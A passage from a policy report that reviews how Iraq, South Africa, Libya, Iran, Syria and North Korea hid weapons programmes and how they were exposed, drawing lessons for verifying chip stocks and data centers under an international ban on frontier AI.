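Iraq nevertheless denied for years ever having an offensive biological programme. Inspectors suspected a factory called Al Hakam, but much of the equipment in such a factory has civilian uses. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned and tried to apply material accounting to Iraq's equipment and growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria.

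UNSCOM found that an Iraqi military purchasing office had imported 39 tons of growth media for the Ministry of Health. Iraq said hospitals needed it to diagnose disease, but hospital laboratories use small amounts and this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, as *New Era Threat* recounts. In December UNSCOM asked several governments for records of sales to Iraq. Israel supplied documents showing that a British company had sold Iraq 10 tons in the 1980s, according to a newspaper account cited by JTA, a Jewish news agency. Iraq could not explain where much of the material had gone. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) put the quantity in question at 17 tonnes.

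Together with inspections and interviews, the missing media convinced UNSCOM that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong", in words quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry. The missing media alone did not prove that Iraq had made weapons. Iraq then offered to settle the biological questions, but only after UNSCOM had closed all the others, as UNSCOM (1995) told the Security Council in June. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted an offensive programme for the first time but denied having put any agents into weapons. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to UNSCOM's investigations and "irrefutable evidence".

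Five weeks later, on 8 August, Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run the country's weapons programmes. Iraq then released a large amount of material, apparently to get ahead of whatever he might reveal, and blamed him for hiding it. Albright counts more than 500,000 pages of documents handed to the IAEA. Iraq also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM had already forced Iraq to admit that the biological programme existed, but Kamel's departure led Iraq to disclose its extent.

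In January 1999 UNSCOM still could not present a biological material balance, because it had no firm figures for what Iraq had obtained or what had become of it (UNSCOM, 1999). A gap in the accounts had been enough to show that Iraq was lying, but not how much, if anything, Iraq still had.

This method would work better for AI chips than for growth media. Bacteria consume growth media, whereas chips last for years, and a cheating state would often have no control over the sales records of the few companies that make them. Accounting for chips this way would still leave gaps, because chips break and change hands.

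The Iraqi case is less encouraging about speed. UNSCOM needed more than four years to get its first admission from a defeated country under heavy sanctions. The inspectors were mostly reconstructing past work, and an active programme might have left fresher traces. But a covert AI project might finish in less time, and inspectors would have much less leverage under an agreement among great powers.

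### Programmes that no longer existed

UNSCOM's *Note for the File* records that Kamel met the head of UNSCOM and an IAEA official in Amman for about three hours on 22 August 1995. According to the Iraq Inquiry's summary, he also told them that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after inspections began and that he had personally ordered the destruction of its chemical weapons.

He was essentially right. Yet according to the Washington Institute, inspectors spent the following years looking for what they believed Iraq had kept, and eventually began investigating the security services they thought were hiding it. Iraq obstructed them, and they left in December 1998. By then the IAEA had built what it called a technically coherent picture of the old nuclear programme and had found no sign that Iraq kept any practical ability to produce weapons material. It added that finding "no indication"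 of banned activity did not prove there was none.

American agencies lost much of their information when the inspectors left. After 1998 the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own in Iraq reporting on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In October 2002 the agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for the government, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make more, and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States led an invasion in March 2003. According to Time, 4,486 American troops, 318 allied troops and untold thousands of Iraqis died in the war.

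After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of mainly American and British experts, could go anywhere in the occupied country and question captured officials. Its first head, David Kay, reported remnants of old programmes, including undeclared laboratories, but no weapons, according to the Acronym Institute. His successor, Charles Duelfer, oversaw the group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), usually called the Duelfer report. PBS (2004) reported that he said he had expected to find more.

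Duelfer's team concluded that Saddam had ordered the destruction of his undeclared weapons in July 1991, because the inspections were more intrusive than he had expected and he feared that inspectors would find the weapons. He wanted sanctions lifted first and hoped to restart the programmes later. Only a handful of officials knew of the decision, and Iraq kept poor records of what it had destroyed, so it could not prove its case. Saddam also wanted Iran to believe he was still armed, as he later told the FBI in an interview published by the National Security Archive (2013). He kept up the bluff so well that his own generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

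### Why the absence of evidence looked like deceit

The presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found the intelligence community "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments", in a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association. The commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and lied about its programmes, but criticised analysts for letting that suspicion become a presumption. They came to require proof that Iraq had no weapons, and no such proof was available.

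The missed enrichment programme played a large part in this. Analysts knew that Iraq had fooled them before 1991, and in 2002 some feared another such surprise, so they treated a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Before the war, several human sources said that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers dismissed such reports as disinformation. In twelve years, the agencies produced no paper examining whether Saddam might have destroyed his stocks.

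A dispute over aluminium tubes shows how hard it had become to change the agencies' minds. Iraq tried to buy thousands of the tubes abroad, and the CIA concluded that they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Experts at the US Department of Energy and the IAEA thought they were more likely for rockets, and after the war Duelfer's team agreed. The CIA treated the rocket explanation as a probable cover story, which left Iraq no way to explain the tubes innocently.

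The estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile rested largely on gaps in Iraq's old accounts and on its capacity to produce the weapons, with little direct evidence that they existed. Analysts also thought they saw a recent increase in activity at ammunition depots. The WMD Commission found that the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites from 2001 to 2002, and that the analysts did not know how much it had grown. Some of the apparent increase in activity may have come from having more photographs. The analysts had probably mistaken ordinary military maintenance and supply for movements of chemical weapons.

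Errors in one field then spread to others. Nearly all the information about mobile biological laboratories came from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical programme, but Curveball's reports changed their minds. They reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

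It is still disputed whether political pressure contributed. The commission found no evidence that it had altered the analysts' judgments, though analysts told its staff that the approaching war had led them to assume the worst. The British government's Downing Street memo of July 2002, included in the National Security Archive's collection, contains the line "intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Both accounts can be true, since analysts may make an honest mistake that suits leaders who have already decided. Suspicion also extended beyond the governments seeking war. Albright wrote in the October 2002 revision of his study that the absence of inspectors raised deep concern that Iraq was making steady progress towards nuclear weapons.

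According to an extract in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), a 2006 CIA review similarly found that analysts had not spent enough time considering whether Iraq had changed. It also found that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate.

### Unexplained gaps under an AI ban

Analysts could easily make the same mistake with chips. Suppose a country's import records show 50,000 AI chips, but inspectors can find only 48,000. The missing 2,000 might be in a secret data center, but they might also have failed and been scrapped, or the records might be wrong. The gap is a reason to investigate. If analysts instead counted the 2,000 chips as part of the country's hidden capacity, and others built on that estimate, they would be repeating what the agencies did with Iraq's chemical weapons.

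Some gaps in the records are avoidable. Iraq destroyed its weapons in secret and then spent more than a decade failing to prove it. In early 2003 UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, still had 29 groups of unresolved questions about missiles, munitions and chemical and biological weapons. An AI agreement could require owners to record chip failures as they happen and to scrap chips only in front of inspectors. It would help to start on the first day, before anyone had a reason to doubt the records.

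Better records would not help much with a government that wanted others to overestimate it. A state that feared its neighbours might let them believe it had a powerful AI system in reserve when it had none, and might turn inspectors away to protect the bluff. Saddam bluffed like this about his weapons, at enormous risk to himself, and the American agencies did not seriously consider that he might be bluffing.

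Inspectors were still the best protection against a false alarm. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, and the IAEA judged the aluminium tubes correctly while the CIA was still misjudging them. But the governments that wanted to invade did not have to accept the inspectors' findings, and they went to war before the inspections were finished.

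## How did South Africa and Libya hide their nuclear programmes, and how did each come to light?

South Africa completed six nuclear devices between 1979 and 1989, mostly in its own factories, and took them apart before admitting that they had existed. Libya tried to buy a nuclear programme from a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. American and British intelligence agencies were following that network years before Libya had anything that worked. The two countries may have spent similar sums, but Libya needed far more from abroad. Anyone building frontier AI in secret would also depend on outside suppliers, because so few companies can make the chips.

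### A few hundred people

South Africa mined its own uranium and had sent scientists to Europe and the United States for training. It had not joined the NPT, so building nuclear weapons did not violate the treaty, and inspectors had no right to enter its enrichment plant.

South Africa began enrichment research secretly in the 1960s in a small warehouse in Pretoria, according to a history published by ISIS, the Washington research institute that Albright founded. As more people learned of the project, the government decided it could no longer hide it. In 1970 it announced a civilian enrichment programme and kept only the purpose secret. The people involved still disagree about when that purpose became military. Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, maintained that the early research was for mining explosives and that the official aim changed only in about 1977.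 The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) puts the change in 1974, when the prime minister approved a small nuclear deterrent.

In 1979 the South African government gave the job of building nuclear weapons to Armscor, the state arms manufacturer. Armscor put its factory, known as Circle, inside a vehicle-testing ground near Pretoria. In the early 1980s the programme employed about 100 people. Only 20 of them built the devices, and most of the others worked in administration and security. By 1989 the workforce had grown to 300. These figures come from ISIS and seem to leave out the enrichment plant, which the Atomic Energy Corporation ran.

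Stumpf put the total cost of South Africa's programme at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The rand had lost much of its value by 1995, so the dollar cost was higher when the money was spent, but it was still a small fraction of the $5–10 billion that Davis and Kay estimated for Iraq.

South Africa could keep its nuclear programme small because it had limited uses for the bomb. The government planned neither to confirm nor to deny that it had one. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it would privately tell the United States about the bomb, and if help still didn't come, it would conduct an underground test. A few simple devices were enough for this plan, and in 1985 the government limited the total to seven.

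South Africa's programme could also proceed slowly. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) describes a serious safety defect that engineers found in about 1982, which *Revisiting South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) also covers in detail. Armscor did not finish its first fully approved weapon until August 1987. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected the programme for the IAEA, points out that most of the usable weapons date from 1988 and 1989, when the war they were supposed to deter was ending. Stumpf had described an orderly pace of a little under one weapon a year.

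South Africa bought machine tools, furnaces and other equipment abroad, in breach of the sanctions against apartheid, but most of these goods were not on nuclear export control lists. The Institute for Science and International Security judged that South Africa depended on imports less than Iraq or Pakistan did. The secrecy rules at the Circle facility forced engineers to make many parts themselves, which slowed them down but gave foreign suppliers less to notice.

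### The Kalahari test site

The programme's most conspicuous project was a test site at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, where workers drilled two deep shafts between 1975 and 1977. A Soviet satellite spotted the preparations. On 6 August 1977, a Soviet representative delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev to President Jimmy Carter about them, according to *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson, 2006). American satellites then photographed the site, and the Wilson Center (2013) reports that analysts later agreed it was for nuclear testing.

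The Soviet Union may have known earlier. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for Moscow, told the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) that Soviet officials had shown the Americans evidence of the programme in 1976. He said the Soviets mentioned a military strike on the enrichment plant as one option, and that the Americans rejected it.

Western governments put heavy pressure on South Africa. France's foreign minister warned of "grave consequences" for relations, while French companies had a contract to build two power reactors near Cape Town. South Africa abandoned the site within weeks. An American official had told The Washington Post that he was 99 percent certain the construction was for an atomic test. It was a test site, but South Africa did not yet have enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Its officials later said they had planned a rehearsal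 with a dummy core, and ISIS and Kelley both accept this account.

South Africa called off the test after it was exposed but continued the programme. Kelley writes that the embarrassed government blamed scientists unused to military security and therefore moved the weapons work to Armscor. Foreign governments had found one site but had no right to inspect the others, so their discovery mainly made South Africa more careful. The same could happen under an AI agreement if an intelligence agency exposed a suspicious data center and inspectors could not follow up quickly at related sites.

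### The flash over the South Atlantic

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light somewhere over the South Atlantic. According to Richelson, such flashes had accompanied a nuclear test in more than forty earlier cases. Suspicion fell on South Africa. A panel appointed by the White House concluded that an object had probably hit the satellite, but the Defense Intelligence Agency and analysts at several nuclear laboratories disagreed.

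South Africa probably did not cause the flash. It did not load its first device until that November, and the IAEA's later study of its production records supported its claim that it had too little enriched uranium in September. Stumpf said that South African monitoring stations had measured no fallout. Kelley reports that most outside experts now believe Israel carried out a test, partly because underwater sound recordings are consistent with an explosion. Some claim that South Africa helped, which Stumpf denied. The United States still officially holds that the flash was not a nuclear test, though Kelley notes that the Carter administration was under strong political pressure to reach that conclusion.

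The satellite worked as designed, but governments and experts still disagree about what it detected. Evidence from any single instrument used to enforce an AI ban could be disputed in the same way, especially if some of the governments judging the evidence would prefer not to find a violation.

### Widely suspected, officially unknown

Dan Smith, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes in the preface to Kelley's study that South Africa's programme was not "a very big secret", since most government and private analysts in the 1980s assumed it existed. But outsiders knew few details. Five years after South Africa announced its enrichment process, the CIA still could not say exactly how it worked. In October 1984 American intelligence judged that South Africa "probably has the capability to produce nuclear weapons on short notice", according to a summary of the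 CIA's *Trends in South Africa's Nuclear Security Policies and Programs* (1984). By then South Africa had already completed two devices. CIA documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since '70s Told* (1990) were more confident but mistaken, stating that South Africa had almost certainly carried out the 1979 test.

The intelligence agencies correctly judged in 1977 that outside pressure could delay a South African bomb but not prevent one. They knew much more about the government's intentions than about what it had built. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that Circle, the facility where South Africa built its bombs, was "essentially invisible" to foreign intelligence.

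The secret was harder to keep at home. Two employees at another Armscor plant worked out from Circle's technical questions that it was developing a more advanced weapon, and began to speculate about it publicly. Kelley writes that the government briefed them on the programme and then silenced them under the Official Secrets Act. When the programme was being dismantled, Armscor posted guards along the road used for its uranium shipments, but withdrew them after local residents began asking what was going on.

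F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, as the war in Angola and the Cold War were ending. He soon stopped production, and in February 1990 he ordered the weapons dismantled in secret. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and accepted inspections that September. It declared its weapons-grade uranium but did not say what the uranium had been for. The treaty did not require an explanation, because it covers only what a state has when it joins.

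The uranium made the inspectors suspicious almost at once, according to ISIS, but IAEA rules stopped them from saying so publicly. Acting on Western intelligence, they asked to see Vastrap and a building where scientists had tested the first device. At Vastrap, South African officials told them that the air force used a metal building for storage and as a workshop. The building stood over one of the shafts. Kelley, who places the first visit a year later, recalls that a stand for draining engine oil hid the top of the shaft.

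The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence of nuclear explosive tests at Vastrap and no evidence that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. Both statements were accurate, because no test had taken place and the weapons no longer existed. But nothing in the report showed that South Africa had built six nuclear devices.

Newspapers and the African National Congress, Nelson Mandela's party, kept asking about the uranium. On 24 March 1993, nearly two decades after the prime minister had approved the programme, de Klerk told parliament about the weapons and invited the IAEA to see everything.

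### Checking twenty years of uranium

The inspectors then had to decide whether South Africa had declared all the weapons-grade uranium it had ever made. They had begun with material accounting in late 1991. Natural uranium contains a little uranium-235, the form that bombs need. An enrichment plant moves some of it into a small enriched product and leaves the rest in a much larger quantity of waste, called depleted uranium. The amounts have to balance:

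uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses.

If South Africa had hidden some of the product, the right-hand side would come up short. But poor measurements of the waste could also cause a shortfall, and the plant's managers had never measured the waste precisely because they thought it was nearly worthless. Stumpf explained that the plant's 270 or more cylinders of depleted uranium held far more uranium-235 in total than the weapons-grade product did. If, for example, the waste held 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and the measurements were off by 5 percent, the error would be 50 kilograms, roughly the amount of enriched uranium in one South African device.

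The IAEA's first calculation, in 1992, showed a discrepancy. Its team explained much of the discrepancy using thousands of the plant's operating records, which covered shutdowns, chemical losses and, from 1980 onwards, electricity consumption. The team also estimated how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have produced, given when and how well it had run. South Africa had kept many records from the mid-1970s, although its agreement with the IAEA required it to keep them for only five years.

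Other inspectors investigated the weapons. They compared the factory's log books with its dismantling lists, matched serial numbers on surviving parts, and audited the movement of enriched uranium between Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation. Officials had destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before de Klerk's speech. The IAEA wanted the remaining design information destroyed too, because it could have helped someone else build a bomb. An AI inspectorate would face the same conflict, since the code and logs that show what a training run did might also help someone repeat it.

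In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts of uranium matched what the plant could have produced. The caution was justified, because the method could expose a large false declaration but could not rule out a small one. The CIA director's nonproliferation staff and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed over whether South Africa had declared everything. In 1995 *Rightwing goes nuclear* (Taljaard, 1995), in a South African newspaper, reported an allegation that the country had made 16 devices rather than six, and that right-wing extremists had the other ten. Richelson found in 2006 that no evidence of a false declaration had emerged since the end of apartheid. This is a stronger reason for confidence than the uranium balance alone, because the new government had every opportunity to expose its predecessor.

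It took the IAEA until 2010 to formally conclude that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use. By then it had lost most of its detailed records of the 1993 visits. Kelley writes that some of these records turned up in 2008 and that a file clerk destroyed them the next year.

### Libya's supplier

Libya joined the NPT in 1975. CIA records in the National Security Archive's *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* show that American officials were worried about Libya's intentions long before it had a serious programme. For two decades Libya tried to buy nuclear technology from various countries and achieved little. It lacked South Africa's industry and trained scientists, so it needed a supplier that could sell it almost everything.

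Libya bought centrifuges from a network run by A. Q. Khan, who had stolen centrifuge technology from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used mostly European suppliers to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. Once Pakistan could make its own centrifuges, Kelley explains, Khan began using the network to sell to other countries. Libya started in 1997 with 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for about 200 more, and in 2000 it ordered 10,000 of a better model. The network also sold Libya uranium in a form ready for enrichment, and drawings and instructions for building a bomb.

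Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges needed factories, traders and shippers in several countries. A company in Malaysia made parts, and middlemen in Dubai forwarded them. A South African firm built piping for the planned enrichment plant. Kelley writes that many South Africans ended up in Khan's network after their own country dropped its centrifuge research.

All these people were potential sources for intelligence agencies. By about 2000 the CIA and Britain's MI6 were following the network's dealings from the inside. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who supervised the work in Malaysia, later said publicly that he had passed information to the Americans. The agencies watched the network for about three years instead of shutting it down straight away, because they wanted to map it and protect their sources. During that time Libya kept receiving equipment, and it obtained the bomb drawings in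 late 2001 or early 2002.

In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan envoys approached MI6 to discuss giving up the country's banned weapons. Shipments of nuclear equipment to Libya continued during the talks. That October, the Americans and British tracked a cargo of centrifuge parts from Malaysia through Dubai to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. The owner diverted the ship at their request to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers holding thousands of parts. Libya then let American and British experts visit its weapons sites, and on 19 December it publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

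Officials and historians still argue about why Libya gave up its programme. Members of the Bush administration gave much of the credit to the Iraq war and the seizure. Others point out that Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, had been trying for years to end the sanctions imposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. The talks began seven months before the seizure, so it cannot have prompted them. But it showed Libya how much the agencies knew, and made it much harder to bargain away part of the programme while keeping the rest.

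Libya was still years from a bomb. It had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges for testing and told the IAEA that it had never put uranium through them. It lacked essential parts for the 10,000 centrifuges it had ordered, and apparently had nobody who could use the bomb drawings. Estimates of what it paid Khan's network usually range from $100 million to $200 million. South Africa built six devices, and Stumpf claimed that this cost about the same amount.

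Even a penetrated network could deliver goods unnoticed. Another container of centrifuge parts arrived in Libya in March 2004, and the outside world learned of it because Libya reported it.

### The shells Libya kept

The United States had already accused Libya in the late 1980s of making chemical weapons at a plant in Rabta. After the renunciation, Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,000 empty bombs, and let in inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Western governments presented the country as a model of peaceful disarmament.

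But Libya had not declared several hundred artillery shells and a few other munitions already filled with mustard agent. The inspectors checked the stocks Libya showed them and did not discover the others. Rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, and that November the new government declared the remaining weapons. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012, almost eight years after Libya joined the convention.

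Libya's hidden stock of filled chemical shells was small compared with its declared stock, but it was ready to use. South Africa's production records had at least let inspectors estimate roughly how much it could be hiding. No comparable check revealed Libya's shells, which came to light only after a change of government. Libya's cooperation on nuclear weapons had also made it look more trustworthy about everything else than it was.

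### Buying chips or already having them

Like Libya, a covert AI project that still had to buy its chips would depend on suppliers who could expose it. Almost all AI chips come from TSMC's factories, and a large order would pass through sellers, shippers and installers who might talk or already be working for an intelligence agency. A smuggling network that served several customers would be especially vulnerable, because one informant could expose them all. Smugglers already trade in AI chips, but a large secret data center would need far more of them than a small one.

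A state that had its chips before the ban began would look more like South Africa than Libya. It could use its own staff, buildings and electricity, and would not have to import anything suspicious. Unlike centrifuges for a bomb programme, AI chips are ordinary commercial goods today, so a state could have bought them openly without planning to cheat. The United States and China hold the largest stocks. China also makes some AI chips in its own factories, which makes it even more like South Africa, which mined and enriched its own uranium. The comparison is weaker for most other countries, because foreign manufacturers and sellers would have records of their purchases.

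South Africa also succeeded because it was content with a few simple weapons and did not mind waiting. A state trying to build superintelligence would have a much more ambitious goal. But if the ban were working, the state would not be racing anyone, and a small project that took years might suit it well.

The uranium balance suggests how such a state might escape notice even with good records. If inspectors could account for a million chips to within 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 10,000 chips. Reaching the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in four months would take only 100 chips, but reaching the highest proposed limits in the same time would take 100,000.

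## How often, and how soon, have secret weapons programmes been found?

By the best available count, ten states have tried to build nuclear weapons in secret, and only South Africa succeeded. This is the closest thing to a base rate for covert weapons programmes, but it doesn't show how often they were discovered, because a programme can fail unnoticed or succeed despite suspicion. In the eleven cases compared later in this section, outsiders typically took about four years to suspect a programme and about ten to confirm it.

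### Ten states that hid

The count comes from MIT political scientist Vipin Narang, whose *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017) sorts states by how they pursued the bomb. Some hedged, developing the technology but stopping short of a weapon. Powerful states sprinted, working as fast as they could because nobody could stop them. Others relied on "sheltered pursuit", in which a great power knew roughly what they were doing and protected them anyway. The rest hid, hoping to finish a weapon before anyone could intervene.

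In *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang (2022) applied these categories to 29 states that had at least seriously considered nuclear weapons. Nineteen actively tried to build them and ten succeeded, meaning they tested a weapon or were credibly thought able to test one. The hiders were Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Syria, Taiwan and Yugoslavia. By Narang's dates, hiding lasted between four years (South Korea) and 22 years (Libya), with a median of eight and a half.

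Those periods end when a state stopped hiding, for whatever reason, so they don't measure how long detection took. Pakistan hid from 1972 to 1979 and then finished its bomb under American protection, so two of the ten hiders ended up with nuclear weapons. The other, South Africa, counts as the one successful hider because it wasn't stopped, even though Soviet and American satellites had found its test site two years before it had a device.

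Narang said in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* that most hiders "get caught along the way." This is a fair summary, but ten cases are too few to support a precise rate. Even if the cases were independent, one success in ten would be consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. Narang also calls the evidence on Algeria murky. Switzer (2024), reviewing the book in *Seeking The Bomb*, regards its theory as a heuristic rather than a testable statistical model, and the count deserves the same caution.

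A larger dataset, *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015), covers plants instead of strategies. It lists 241 plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Thirty-one countries built them between 1939 and 2012, and 21 of those countries built at least one in secret, meaning that, according to public sources, the international community did not know about the plant when work began. The dataset does not record when each secret plant became known, so it cannot show how long secrecy lasted. It also excludes any plants that are still hidden, because every entry required at least two independent sources. Fuhrmann and Tkach thought any such plants were most likely recent.

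### Iran

Iran began secret work on uranium-enrichment centrifuges in the 1980s, and American officials suspected a weapons programme by the early 1990s. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group publicly identified a large nuclear site under construction at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and saw an enrichment plant.

Iran did not clearly break its obligations by building Natanz in secret, because the rules it then accepted required it to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But Iran had also tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium at a workshop in Tehran, and had denied it. Iran renovated the workshop before letting inspectors take samples, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Computing leaves no comparable residue, so inspectors who arrived after someone had removed the chips would have much less to find.

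Iran built its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch, a project that follows Iran's weapons programmes. The American, French and British leaders jointly revealed the plant in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about it a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. American officials said they had known about the site for several years. Fordow was discovered before it had enriched any uranium, but Iran still finished the plant and ran it.

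A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment and gave inspectors extensive access, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Iran has kept inspectors out of those sites since, and nuclear facilities were again among the targets in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

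The IAEA now knows less about Iran's uranium than it did before the bombing. It put Iran's stock of 60%-enriched uranium, which is close to weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. In September 2026 it reported that it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

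Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let anyone inspect it. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

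Military action against an illegal data center could have the same side effect. The attackers would destroy some chips, lose track of the others, and probably lose access for their inspectors as well.

### Syria

American and Israeli satellites photographed the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar for years without raising concern. The building stood near the Euphrates with debris lying around it and no defences or suspicious traffic, so it looked like one of the area's many abandoned structures. In March 2007 Israeli intelligence copied the contents of a laptop belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy agency. According to Narang, the Israelis learned only then that the building hid a nearly complete reactor modelled on a North Korean one. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Syrian reactor on 6 September 2007.

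According to Narang, the strike came within weeks of when Syria would have loaded the fuel, after which bombing could have spread radioactive material. To make a bomb, Syria would still have had to run the reactor for some time and then separate the plutonium, and nobody has publicly identified a plant for doing so. Syria cleared the site and denied that the building was a reactor. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that it very likely was.

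It was harder to establish whether Syria had given up its chemical weapons, even with inspectors in the country. The government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to respond with force. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships removed the next year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) soon found gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In 2017 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN blamed the government for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun, which meant that Syria had either kept some of its chemical weapons or made more.

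Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting sites with the new authorities' help in March 2025. The old government had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW has said that more than 100 others may have had a connection with chemical weapons. Many of these may turn out to have had none, but inspectors had spent eleven years in the country, with a treaty right to investigate, without being able to check them.

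### North Korea

In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, would hold a secret reactor or a plutonium plant. North Korea had agreed four years earlier to freeze its known plutonium work, so the suspicion threatened the whole agreement. After months of negotiation, an American team visited in May 1999 and largely ended the false alarm when it found a large set of empty tunnels, unsuitable for a reactor.

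The next American accusation, made in October 2002, was correct. A US envoy told North Korean officials that their country was secretly enriching uranium. Many outside experts doubted this, especially after the Iraq war discredited American intelligence. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery still thought the claim dubious in 2010. In November 2010, North Korea showed a visiting group of American scientists a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. The North Koreans said that the plant held 2,000 centrifuges and that they had started building it only in April 2009. They could hardly have built it so quickly without practising somewhere else, which implied that there was at least one other site the Americans had not seen.

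### The lags compared

In the table, "start" means the decision to begin, the first known work or, for the two undeclared chemical stocks, the false declaration. "Confirmed" means outside evidence or an admission settled the main question for most governments. Several dates are approximate, and most of the programmes have no good public estimate of staff numbers.

| Programme | Start | First suspected | Confirmed | Years to suspicion / confirmation | Staff | What settled it |
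|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1971 | 1979 | 1989 | 8 / 18 | Up to 70,000 (disputed) | A defector |
| South African nuclear weapons | 1974 | 1977 | 1993 | 3 / 19 | 100–300, without the enrichment plant | The government's announcement, then production records |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | 1981 | 1981 | 1991 | 0 / 10 | Up to 27,000 | Post-war inspections and captured documents |
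| Iraqi biological weapons | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 5 / 10 | – | Import records, then an admission |
| Iranian enrichment | 1987 | 1992 | 2003 | 5 / 16 | – | Exiles' disclosure, then inspections |
| Libyan centrifuge purchases | 1997 | 2000 | 2003 | 3 / 6 | – | Informants among the suppliers and a seized cargo |
| North Korean enrichment | 1998 | 2002 | 2010 | 4 / 12 | – | North Korea showed the plant to visitors |
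| Syrian reactor | 2000 | 2007 | 2007 | 7 / 7 | – | Files from an official's laptop |
| Libyan undeclared chemical shells | 2004 | 2011 | 2012 | 7 / 8 | – | A new government's declaration |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 | By 2009 | 2009 | At most 3 / 3 | – | Western intelligence and Iran's own letter |
| Syrian undeclared chemical weapons | 2013 | 2014 | 2017 | 1 / 4 | – | Investigation of a sarin attack |

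The median time was four years to suspicion and ten to confirmation. Neither figure is very reliable, because the programmes are well-documented cases rather than a random sample, and Fordow is only one building in a programme that already has its own row in the table. The starting dates are also debatable. Some satellite evidence suggests that work at Fordow began before 2006, but Iran said it began in 2007. The median time to confirmation is still ten years if Fordow is left out, or if Syria's reactor counts as confirmed only when the IAEA ruled on it.

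Satellite photographs raised or strengthened several of the suspicions, but as far as the public record shows, they never settled a case alone. Insiders, stolen files, import records and physical samples contributed more. Three cases were settled because a government chose to disclose the facts.

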